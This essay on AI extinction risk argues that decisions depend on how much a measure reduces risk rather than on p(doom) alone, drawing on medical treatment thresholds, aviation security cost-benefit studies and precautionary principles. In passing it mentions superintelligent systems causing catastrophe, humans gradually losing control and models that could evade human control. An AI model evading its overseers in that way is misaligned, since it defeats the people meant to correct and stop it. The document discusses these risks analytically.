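# The probability of AI catastrophe and the probability that an intervention averts it

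## The two probabilities and how they combine

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills an enormous number of people, or in the extreme case everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) describes two ways this could happen. People could use AI maliciously, for example to design a virus, or a superintelligent system could itself be the danger.

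Most public argument about such an event concerns how likely it is. Whether to adopt a particular measure against it (a law, a treaty, a research programme, a pause in development) depends on another probability, the probability that the measure changes the outcome. Someone may think catastrophe very likely and also think that a given measure would hardly alter the odds. The slogan "even a one percent chance justifies action" uses the first probability where the decision calls for the second, and so do many of the replies to it. Four quantities keep the two apart:

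- Baseline risk, p: the probability of catastrophe without the measure under discussion. "P(doom)" is the informal name for such a figure.
- Residual risk, q: the probability of catastrophe with the measure.
- Risk reduction, Δ: p minus q, in percentage points.
- Efficacy, e: the share of the baseline risk that the measure removes, which is Δ divided by p.

If a treaty would lower the risk from p = 10% to q = 8%, then Δ is 2 percentage points and e is 20%. If a measure raises the risk, q is greater than p, and both Δ and e are negative.

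The baseline is the world without the intervention but with every other precaution still in place. If governments already license AI laboratories and someone proposes adding inspections, p is the probability of catastrophe with licensing but without inspections.

Both p and q also describe what would happen if someone took or withheld the measure in otherwise identical circumstances. Comparing those who chose to take it with those who did not can give the opposite result. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical drug. Among women assigned at random, 49% survive with the drug and 21% without it. Among women who choose for themselves, 27% of those who take the drug survive, against 70% of those who don't, perhaps because many who choose it are already in an advanced stage of the disease. The randomized trial gives the right p and q, a baseline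 risk of death of 79% and a residual risk of 51%, so Δ is 28 points and efficacy is about 35%. Nobody can run such a trial for AI catastrophe, so both numbers have to come from argument and judgement.

### Expected loss

A probability and a loss are usually combined by multiplying them to get the expected loss. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. If a measure lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q, it lowers the expected loss from p × L to q × L. The measure is therefore worth the difference, Δ × L, where Δ = p − q, before subtracting its cost.

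In *Security ROI*, Bruce Schneier (2008) gives the example of a company that estimates an embarrassing breach would cost it $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any one year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so by this method the company should spend no more than that on prevention. Only a product that stopped every breach would be worth the full $2,000. One that stops half of them is worth $1,000 a year, and one that stops none is worth nothing, even though the probability of a breach (p) and the loss it would cause (L) are the same in each case.

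Schneier complains that the inputs are too easy to change. If the finance chief thinks a breach would cost only $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor finds an analysis that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, a product at ten times the price looks like a good buy. He adds that the problem is worse for rarer and more expensive events, which suggests it is serious for AI catastrophe. Efficacy (e) is multiplied by p and L, so a tenfold error in e changes the result as much as a tenfold error in either of the others, though it attracts less attention.

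### Averting a catastrophe and causing one

A safety measure can also cause a catastrophe. For example, a pause that binds only careful developers might let careless ones take the lead. Δ is therefore the probability that a measure averts a catastrophe minus the probability that it causes one.

If history ran twice, once with the measure and once without, there would be four possible pairs of outcomes.

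| | Catastrophe with the measure | No catastrophe with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without it | Doomed either way | Averted |
| No catastrophe without it | Caused | Safe either way |

The baseline risk p is the sum of the top row, P(averted) + P(doomed either way). The residual risk q is the sum of the left-hand column, P(caused) + P(doomed either way). Subtracting q from p cancels the shared term and leaves Δ = P(averted) − P(caused). Mueller and Pearl derive the same identity for drugs, where the average effect of a treatment equals the probability that it benefits a patient minus the probability that it harms one.

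Their simplest illustration is a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. The average effect is zero in both cases, so a policy maker who counts deaths may treat them as equivalent, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug may well not.

In the larger example from the same paper, men and women each gain 28 percentage points in the random trial. Mueller and Pearl then add an invented survey of what people chose for themselves and how they fared. The combined data show that the drug saves 28% of the women and kills none of them, while it saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. Advertising the drug to men on the basis of the 49% would overstate its net benefit by three quarters.

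Such a clean split is possible only when the data happen to allow it. *What's the Harm? (2022)*, a statistical paper on the fraction of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, starts from the fact that even experimental data cannot identify that fraction and can at best bound it. With AI there is a single history and no control group, so it is even harder to estimate separately the probability that an intervention averts a catastrophe and the probability that it causes one.

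The probability that a measure averts catastrophe may also be a poor guide to decisions when outcomes are fundamentally random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies systems whose outcomes stay random even after every cause is fixed. In the simplest version, with no hidden causes, the chance that a measure averts the bad outcome is p × (1 − q), where p is the risk without the measure and q is the risk with it, because the two outcomes are independent. A measure that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% then has about a 9.0% chance of averting a catastrophe and about an 8.9% chance of causing one. Both figures seem large, but only the difference between them, 0.1 percentage points, matters for a decision based on expected loss.

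### The ceiling on averting

The probability that a measure averts a catastrophe cannot exceed the baseline risk. A measure can only avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have come. Every history in which it succeeds is therefore one of the histories that make up p, and a part cannot be more probable than the whole. In the table, "averted" is one cell of the top row. Since the probability of causing a catastrophe is never below zero, Δ cannot exceed the probability of averting one either, and the three stand in order:

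Δ ≤ P(averted) ≤ p

Mueller and Pearl's version for a randomized trial adds an upper bound of 1 − q, because any world that a measure saves must survive. Watson and Beckers prove that these bounds stay the same when the underlying mechanisms are irreducibly random, so the analysis doesn't assume that the future is fixed in advance.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much an intervention can reduce the risk. If p is one in a billion, then no treaty or technical breakthrough, however good, has more than one chance in a billion of averting an AI catastrophe. Someone who really believes p is that small has good grounds for suspecting a Pascal's mugging, in which a minute probability of an enormous benefit seems to oblige a person to accept an absurd offer. But a large p does not guarantee a large risk reduction. If p is 90% and a measure removes one millionth of that risk, the reduction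 is only 0.9 in a million.

A high baseline also gives a measure no advantage over a low one when Δ is the same. Suppose one measure lowers the risk from 99% to 98% and another lowers it from 2% to 1%. The baselines differ about fiftyfold, but each measure has a Δ of one percentage point, and the bounds put each one's probability of averting catastrophe between 1% and 2%.

### The break-even probability

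Bring in the cost of the measure, C. It is worth taking, on expected loss, when Δ × L exceeds C. Since Δ is e × p, the condition is e × p × L > C, and dividing through gives the lowest baseline risk at which a measure with positive efficacy pays for itself:

p* = C / (e × L)

As a worked example, let the loss be the lives of all 340 million people in the United States. The federal government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). L is then $3.4 quadrillion. Let the measure cost $34 billion, or $100 per resident.

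| Efficacy e | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | 0.001% |
| 0.001 | a thousandth | 1% |
| 0.0001 | a ten-thousandth | 10% |
| 0.00001 | a hundred-thousandth | 100% |
| 0.000001 | a millionth | 1,000% |

A perfect measure is justified if the baseline risk is at least one in 100,000. If the measure removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%, the figure in the slogan. In the last row, the threshold is above 100%, so the measure would not be justified even if catastrophe were certain, because removing a millionth of the risk would then be worth $3.4 billion, a tenth of the price. The same requirement produces all five thresholds: at $10 million a life, a one-in-100,000 cut in the risk of death is worth $100 per person, so a measure at that price is justified if its Δ is at least one in 100,000, whatever combination of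 p and e produces it.

The example deliberately counts only some people's lives. Extending the same value to the more than eight billion people alive would multiply L by about 24 and divide every threshold by the same number. The threshold in the last row would fall to roughly 42%, so a certain catastrophe would then justify the spending. Giving weight to future generations would lower it further. A critic who uses this formula to dismiss a measure therefore needs to defend a value for L as well as for e. But for any finite L, a low enough efficacy pushes the threshold past 100%, and a measure with zero efficacy has no threshold.

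Stewart and Mueller (2013) apply this arithmetic to airline security in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. They compute the net benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack without it, times the loss, times the reduction in risk, minus the cost. (Their symbol for the reduction in risk, ΔR, is a proportion, so it corresponds to e here, not Δ.) They then solve for the probability at which the net benefit is zero. A secondary barrier that shields the cockpit while its door is open pays for itself if the annual chance of an otherwise successful attack is above 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. For the programme that arms pilots, the threshold is 2%. For the Federal Air Marshal Service, which costs $1.2 billion a year, it is more than two such attacks every year. All three measures are meant to prevent a repeat of September 11, but their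 thresholds differ by a factor of more than 400 because they differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk.

Airport body scanners are a real policy for which the threshold probability can exceed 100%. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) put the scanners' cost at $1.2 billion a year, the loss from a downed airliner at $2 billion to $50 billion, and the reduction in risk at 5 to 10%. The midpoints of those ranges give a p* of about 62% a year, in line with their finding that, using average values, the scanners are cost-effective only if there would be more than one attack every two years. For 90% confidence that the scanners are cost-effective, the attack probability has to exceed 160 to 330% a year. An annual figure above 100% makes sense for bombings, since several can happen in a year, but not for extinction, which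 can happen only once.

Stewart and Mueller favour the break-even method because it doesn't require the analyst to forecast terrorism. The calculation produces a threshold, and officials can then judge whether the threat exceeds it. The method also appeals to people who would rather not defend a value of p(doom), but they still have to estimate e. Stewart and Mueller note that someone confident of p can instead solve for the least efficacy a measure needs, which is C / (p × L). At a baseline risk of 10%, the $34 billion measure has to remove at least one ten-thousandth of that risk.

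### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease they cannot confirm and the treatment is itself risky. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the problem its standard form in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. They looked for the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does better on average than not treating. These thresholds can differ widely, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs fast treatment, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

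The algebra, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, compares four outcomes: sick or healthy, with treatment or without. Let B be how much better a sick patient does with the treatment than without it, and H how much worse a healthy one does. If the probability of disease is P, treating gains P × B on average and loses (1 − P) × H. The two balance at

P = H / (B + H), or 1 / (1 + B/H)

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of benefits nine times the harms, which puts the threshold at 10%. If the drug does nothing for the sick, B is zero and the threshold is 100%.

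The break-even formula for catastrophe is a special case of the treatment threshold. Suppose the treatment costs C whether or not the patient is sick, and removes a share e of a loss L that only the sick suffer. Then B is eL − C and H is C. Their sum is eL, so the threshold is C / (eL).

B therefore already includes efficacy, and the threshold depends on both the disease and the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer (*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, 1980) derive their thresholds from the benefits and risks "of a specific treatment", along with the reliability and risks of the diagnostic test. There is no single probability of malaria at which one should act regardless of the treatment, and by the same reasoning there is no single p(doom) at which one should act regardless of the intervention. Felder and Mayrhofer (*Threshold analysis*, 2018) think the original model is incomplete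 because its only explicit uncertainty is about the diagnosis, so they add the risk that the treatment fails. A doctor who cares only about average outcomes can include that risk in B.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also tested whether physicians behave this way. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and of acute myeloid leukaemia. In every version of the embolism case the probability of disease was 50%, and only the ratio of benefit to harm changed. Across the cases, fewer participants chose to treat as that ratio fell. The sample was small. The first version of each case also included the rule that treatment is right above a stated probability, so the result is better evidence that physicians can take a treatment's efficacy into account than that they do so unprompted.

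### Percent and percentage points

Medical researchers call Δ the "absolute risk reduction" and e the "relative risk reduction", and writers on AI often need these terms. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose scientific advisory panel he had agreed to join. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

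The calculation is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, because a thousandth of a population of more than eight billion is more than eight million. If it means 0.1% of the existing risk, the answer depends on p and matches the first only if extinction is certain. If p is 10%, the cut is 0.01 percentage points and saves about 800,000 expected lives. If p is 1%, it saves about 80,000. If p is 30% within five years, a figure that Gowers says some circles would not find extreme, it saves about two and a half million.

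His arithmetic fits the absolute reading, and on that reading he starts from the right quantity. He doesn't need an estimate of p, except that p must be at least 0.1% for a cut of 0.1 percentage points to be possible, because an intervention can't remove more risk than there is. The calculation gives no reason to think that mathematicians would achieve a cut of that size. He only says what follows if they do. If the baseline risk is 1%, they would have to remove a tenth of the entire risk, which is more demanding than "a tenth of a percent" sounds.

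Clinical researchers commonly assume that a treatment has the same relative effect on everyone. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) explain in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that absolute benefit is then proportional to baseline risk. A drug that halves mortality saves ten patients out of a hundred if twenty would have died, and one if two would have died. Under this assumption, a higher p makes an intervention more valuable, and people who argue for AI safety from a high p(doom) tacitly rely on the same assumption.

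If a treatment does even a little harm, its efficacy varies with the baseline risk. Suppose the drug that halves mortality also kills one patient in 200. At a baseline risk of 20%, the net gain is 9.5 percentage points and the efficacy is 47.5%. At 2%, the gain is half a point and the efficacy is 25%. At 0.5%, the drug kills more people than it saves. This is one reason why *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends that trials report both absolute and relative reductions at each level of baseline risk.

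Efficacy can also fall when risk is very high. Wang and colleagues point out that assuming a constant relative effect is an empirical convention with no theory behind it. Their untested hypothesis is that patients at moderate risk benefit most and those at very high risk benefit less.

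## The argument from even a one percent chance

Written out in steps, the slogan "even a one percent chance justifies action" is a short argument:

1. There is at least a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. The loss would be immense.
3. Therefore we must act.

Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because neither premise is about whether anything can reduce the risk. The argument also needs the premise that some available measure lowers the risk by enough to justify its cost. By the break-even formula, the less of the risk a measure removes, the larger the loss must be relative to the cost for the measure to be worth taking.

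Human extinction would be so large a loss that many measures to prevent it would pass, and people who use the slogan might answer that almost any would. But no loss is large enough to justify a measure that does nothing or makes things worse, and the 1% figure does not show which measures those are.

The first premise is reasonable. A 1% chance is an ordinary probability, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares it to the share of people who have red hair or coeliac disease. But the figure still needs support. Some people who cite it have reasons for their estimate, while others use it because it sounds too small to dispute.

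### What the authors claim about remedies

Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) addresses fellow philosophers who dismiss AI risk. He argues that artificial superintelligence is a matter of time, that we can't be confident it is more than a decade away, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. He thinks humans could gradually lose control even without a sudden jump in capabilities. He argues that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and he counts as credible "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, "technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive". He concludes that AI risk "warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures".

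Chappell's 1% is the probability that superintelligence arrives, so the baseline risk of catastrophe, p, is smaller. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade and, if it arrives, a one in ten chance of killing everyone, p for that decade is 0.1%. A measure with a given cost would then have to be ten times as effective to be worth funding as it would if p were 1%. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell regards anything around 0.1% to 5% as a reasonable estimate of the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century.

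Chappell does not claim that any particular measure would lower the risk. In a footnote, he leaves open what form the response should take and explains that he is only answering people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing. One commenter challenged this missing premise, arguing that nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist yet and that most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

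The commenter's belief that superintelligence will need something entirely different from present AI systems is a weaker reason for pessimism than it looks. The belief may be true, but efficacy is the share of the baseline risk that a measure removes, so it depends only on how the measure performs in scenarios where catastrophe would otherwise happen. If superintelligence arrives within a decade, it will probably have grown out of present systems, and research on those systems is then most likely to be relevant. The scenarios where researchers studied the wrong technology mostly have no near-term catastrophe to avert. This argument doesn't prove that the research works.

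Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) does state the missing premise, though briefly. Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, was advising people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He wanted them to spend less time on the moral importance of future generations and start from the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. He writes that believing these claims "is enough to justify the core action relevant points of EA".

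That sentence alone is the slogan, but elsewhere in the post Nanda writes that reducing the likelihood of these outcomes "is tractable", and that reducing the risk from some unknown future kind of AI seems much less so. He also acknowledges an implicit claim that it is reasonable to invest heavily in averting an extreme outcome even though the effort may turn out to be unnecessary. Here he allows for the possibility that no catastrophe was coming, but not for the possibility that one was coming and the effort made no difference. He compares the case to bridges and planes, which everyone wants to have safety records far better than 0.1%. Engineers know how to make bridges safer, so an argument about bridges can leave unstated the premise that effort reduces the risk.

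One reader objected that the relevant probability is "the chance that your efforts could make a marginal difference", which is much lower than the chance of catastrophe. Nanda told another reader that a 1% chance of extinction, from a problem with fewer than 500 people working on it, felt "totally sufficient". A commenter under Nanda's post answered that people also need "a good plan for actually making the problem better, the 1% lower", and added that many people in AI and biosecurity think incautious action would make things substantially worse. If they are right about a given measure, its Δ is negative.

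Other commenters supplied the missing premise by estimating how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. One supposed that $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Over seven generations of eight billion people each, that comes to about $1,780 per life saved, which is comparable to about $4,500 for a malaria programme. Another estimated that the same cut would cost less than $10 billion, relying partly on someone who had thought about it for a few hours. A third expected the next $10 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point, and later spending to have far less effect.

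Like Gowers's calculation, these calculations start from Δ and don't need an estimate of p. Suppose only the eight billion people now alive count. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs $100 billion, saving a life costs $12,500, which is more than it costs through the malaria programme. If the same reduction costs $10 billion, saving a life costs $1,250, which is less than through the malaria programme. Two donors could therefore agree on Nanda's 1% and still give to different causes because they disagree about how much it costs to reduce it.

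The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology make the argument with an analogy to flying in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin 2023). They ask readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when "half the engineers who built it tell you there is a 10 percent chance" that it will crash and kill everyone on it, and then ask, "Would you still board?" The 10% figure comes from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

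Harari and colleagues also claim that a remedy exists. "We can still choose which future we want with A.I.," they write, and they say the first step is to "buy time" to upgrade institutions and learn to master the technology. They answer one objection to a slowdown, that the West would lose to China, by arguing that uncontrolled deployment could itself cause the West to lose. They don't estimate how much the extra time would lower the 10% probability.

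### Staying off the plane

The aeroplane comparison is persuasive because the passenger has a nearly perfect remedy. Staying at the gate cuts the passenger's risk of dying in the crash from 10% to zero, so its efficacy is 1, and the passenger gives up only a trip. If a life is valued at $10 million, staying is worth $1 million. If the chance of a crash were 1%, staying would still be worth $100,000, which is more than almost any trip is worth, so the slogan is sound for the passenger. It is also sound for anyone who alone controls a hazard and can refrain while giving up little, such as a laboratory deciding whether to create a deadly virus that nobody else could make.

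Now suppose the plane is already in the air, and the passenger's only option is to buy a device that prevents one crash in a thousand. With a 1% chance of a crash, the device is worth $100. Acting is worth a thousand times less than it was at the gate, even though the baseline risk and the loss are the same.

Most people are already exposed to the risk from AI, and they can't opt out of it as a passenger can by refusing to board a plane. Harari and colleagues write that technology companies are racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". A person who refuses to use chatbots faces the same risk of extinction as one who uses them all day.

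A company that builds AI has more control, but only over its own share of the risk. Suppose the total risk is 10% and one company accounts for a quarter of it. If the company stops and its rivals carry on as before, the risk falls to 7.5%, an efficacy of 25%. If the rivals hire its staff and take over its customers, they might bring back four fifths of the risk it removed, which would leave the total at 9.5% and the efficacy at only 5%. If they are also less careful than the company that left, the total could rise above 10%.

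The comparison holds to the extent that humanity as a whole could remove nearly all of the risk by not building the dangerous systems. But humanity doesn't decide as one passenger does, so somebody has to campaign for a rule that others must obey. A campaign's efficacy is the amount by which it raises the chance of the rule, multiplied by the share of the risk the rule would remove. If a campaign raises the chance of a worldwide ban from 2% to 3%, and the ban would remove 90% of the risk, the campaign removes 0.9% of the risk. That could be excellent value for money, but it is about a hundredth of the share the passenger removes by staying at the gate.

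Giving up AI also means losing more than a flight. Harari and colleagues grant that AI could help to defeat cancer and solve the climate and energy crises, but argue that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That would be decisive if collapse were certain, but at a 10% risk the foundation holds nine times out of ten. Giving up AI altogether then makes sense only if the loss from a collapse is at least roughly ten times as large as the benefits forgone. They propose a slower pace, which gives up less of the benefit but also removes less of the risk, unless people use the time well.

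Noah Giansiracusa, a computer science professor, objected to the comparison on different grounds. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* quotes him calling it "wildly misleading". He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, whereas the AI figures are "just made-up numbers" from experts who benefit if AI seems powerful. This is an objection to p. How much it matters depends on the remedy. A passenger who can stay at the gate doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 1%, because refusing to board is right either way. If a remedy is expensive and only partly effective, the break-even probability may lie between those two figures, in which case the quality of the estimate matters a great deal.

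### The ten percent estimates of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that one in ten was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, and he has elsewhere called such figures wild guesses.

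These are statements about baseline risk, and people who take that risk seriously favour very different responses. International Business Times reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants limits on deploying models that could evade human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a complete stop to training superhuman systems, and Coxon has suggested agreements between companies on the pace of development. The Los Angeles Times reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator establishes safety rules, and that a new Californian law sets up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support or oppose any of these measures.

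Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Someone who believes him could fund much more alignment research or demand that development stop until a plan exists. Choosing between these responses requires a view of how much each would achieve.

A published forecast may also differ from the p needed for a decision. People who forecast extinction usually try to account for what governments and companies will do, so their figures already include some chance that a given measure goes ahead. Suppose one forecaster thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 15% to 5% and has an even chance of coming into force. Another thinks the risk is 10% with or without the treaty. Both report 10%, although only the first thinks the treaty would reduce the risk.

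### Choosing between measures

Even a precise and agreed value of p would not show which of two measures against the same catastrophe gives more protection for the money. A measure's return per dollar is e × p × L / C. Since p and L are the same for both measures, they cancel out of the comparison, leaving e / C, the share of the risk removed per dollar.

Suppose that inspections of AI laboratories cost $1 billion and remove 2% of the risk, while limits on computing power cost $10 billion and remove 5%. Inspections then remove 2% of the risk per billion dollars and the limits remove 0.5%, so inspections remove four times as much risk per dollar. This ratio is the same whether p is 1% or 50%. People who share Hinton's 10% estimate or Yudkowsky's near-certainty should therefore rank the two measures the same way if they agree about e and C.

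The baseline risk matters again when a government is deciding how much to spend in total. If it can afford either of these measures but can adopt only one, choosing the limits over inspections would remove an extra 3% of the risk for an extra $9 billion. The extra spending is worthwhile if p × L is above $300 billion. With the $3.4 quadrillion loss from the earlier worked example, any p above about 0.009% is enough. A 1% risk therefore supports the larger programme, but only if the limits do remove 5% of the risk. If they remove no more than inspections do, the extra $9 billion buys nothing.

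The probability of catastrophe, p, also does not cancel when the measures address different catastrophes. Nanda's figures are 1% for AI and 0.1% for biological risks. If the loss is the same in both cases, a dollar spent on biosecurity is the better buy only if it removes more than ten times as large a share of its risk as a dollar spent on AI. Biosecurity could easily meet that condition if only a few thousandths of one percent of the AI risk can be removed at the going price.

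Stewart and Mueller examine a choice of this kind in their study of aviation security. The Federal Air Marshal Service's budget would be cut by three quarters, to $300 million a year, while spending on armed pilots would double to $44 million a year and every US airliner would get a secondary cockpit barrier, for $13.5 million a year. The new package would cost about $860 million a year less. If it removes at least as much of the risk, it is the better choice whatever the probability of an attack.

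### Finding out what would work

The slogan is easiest to defend if "action" includes investigation. A 1% chance of an enormous loss can justify funding a search for measures worth taking, even if nobody yet knows of one. Chappell concludes by calling for "urgent further investigation" before mentioning precautions, and the call for investigation is well supported.

In the worked example, 1% of $3.4 quadrillion is $34 trillion. Suppose a $100 million research programme has some chance of discovering a measure that costs $34 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. The discovery would be worth about $3.4 trillion after paying for the measure, so the research pays for itself if its chance of success is better than about one in 34,000. Few people who accept the 1% would think the chance of success is that low.

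The argument still needs the missing premise, though in a much weaker form. Research is useful only if some possible finding would change what people do while they still have time to act. A study whose recommendations every government would ignore is useless, whatever p is. Each failed search also lowers the chance that the next one will succeed, so an argument for spending the first $100 million doesn't automatically justify spending the hundredth $100 million.

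The people investigating whether AI risk can be reduced may be too optimistic. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* gives distrust of effective altruism's optimism as a major reason for its author's choice to donate to malaria prevention instead of reducing existential risk. It argues that the movement selects for ambitious people and encourages them never to call a problem insurmountable. If so, their reports that the problem is tractable are weaker evidence than they seem. That is a reason to fund independent tests of whether measures work, and a 1% risk could justify these tests as it could other investigation.

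### Cheney's one percent doctrine

According to the journalist Ron Suskind, a cruder form of the slogan once guided American policy. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard intelligence that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. Suskind reads out Cheney's reply, which gave his book its title, in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...", and added that "It's not about our analysis".

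Cheney's rule goes further than the AI slogan because it treats a 1% chance as a certainty, which makes every response appear a hundred times as valuable as it is. Someone who multiplies a very large loss by 1% still takes the low probability into account. In the worked example, a measure that removes a hundred-thousandth of a 1% risk is worth $340 million, but it would seem to be worth $34 billion if officials treated the catastrophe as certain.

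The rule also leaves out what the response would achieve. Questioning a few known scientists takes little effort and might remove most of the risk they pose, so a 1% chance is ample reason to do it. Invading a country is enormously expensive and might remove little of that risk or even add to it. Cheney's sentence applies equally to both responses. His colleagues must have made some distinctions in practice, because the administration obviously did not respond to every one-percent threat as if it were certain, as Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) remarks. A government that followed the rule when faced with a hundred unrelated threats of 1% each would mount a hundred full responses, although on average only one of the threats would be real.

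In *Terror, Security, and Money*, political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart (2011) examined what the United States had gained from its security spending since September 11. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), puts the increase in domestic security spending over the decade at more than $1 trillion. They accuse officials of "probability neglect", which means focusing on worst cases and giving too little weight to how likely they are. Among the errors they list is adding probabilities that should be multiplied. If an attack needs two independent steps to succeed and each has a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1%, but adding gives 20%.

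In an article for Slate, Mueller and Stewart use the same formula as in their aviation studies, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the loss and the reduction in risk. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they argue that without these factors it is impossible to judge whether security measures reduce risk enough to justify their costs. An official who proved that an attack was likely would therefore have supplied only one of the three factors. The website Privacy SOS reports their conclusion that officials would have to thwart four major attacks a day to justify counterterrorism spending as a whole.

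The measures also did some harm. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart attribute 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra passenger screening. Some of those people would have avoided flying after the attacks even without the extra screening. The deaths that screening itself caused count against it in Δ, just as the catastrophes a safety measure might cause count against that measure.

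Mueller and Stewart's criticism of homeland security is persuasive in large part because data on terrorism are available. Terrorists have attacked often enough to show how frequently they succeed and how much damage they do, and insurers stake their own money on estimates based on that record. Mueller and Stewart can therefore ask why the Department of Homeland Security doesn't make such estimates too. An AI safety agency could use the same formula, but it would have no record of past extinctions to draw on and no insurance prices to check its answer against.

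## Precautionary principles and the requirement that the remedy work

Precautionary principles are rules that call for protective measures before anyone has proved that a harm will occur. They arose partly because regulators had often waited for proof that a substance was dangerous and got it too late to prevent severe damage, as with asbestos and lung disease, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Under these rules, uncertainty about a threat does not excuse inaction, so they look like a respectable form of the one percent slogan. The slogan lacks the premise that some available measure lowers the risk. Whether a precautionary principle supplies that premise depends on the version.

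### Manson's three parts

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) starts from his analysis. The damage condition specifies the harm an activity might do. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. The remedy specifies the response, which can be anything from research into alternatives to a complete halt. A version for AI might read: if a kind of AI system could kill everyone, and there is some scientific evidence that it would, then governments must stop companies from building it.

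The damage condition describes the loss, L, the knowledge condition describes the evidence for the baseline risk, p, and the remedy names an action. None of these parts requires the action to reduce the risk, so "if AI might kill everyone, companies must print a warning on the login page" is a well-formed precautionary principle.

Turner and Hartzell saw this gap in the 1998 Wingspread statement, which they call the closest thing to a canonical version of the precautionary principle. It requires "precautionary measures" without saying which. People sometimes take precautions they know to be useless, mainly for the benefit of onlookers, so Turner and Hartzell tried a version that demands "what they judge to be the most effective precautionary measures". They then found a problem with this version. The less evidence a rule needs before it applies, the less anyone will know about the causes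 of the harm, and so about which measure would prevent it. In the case of AI, arguing that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would behave gives a reason to worry but also weakens the case for any particular safeguard.

The difficulty is smaller for some remedies than for others. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity and making its harm less likely, reducing the damage, or repairing it afterwards. Abstaining takes little causal knowledge, because an activity that nobody carries out does no harm, although a ban works only if people obey it. If somebody does build the system, its designers must understand the danger for a safeguard to work.

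### What each version requires of the remedy

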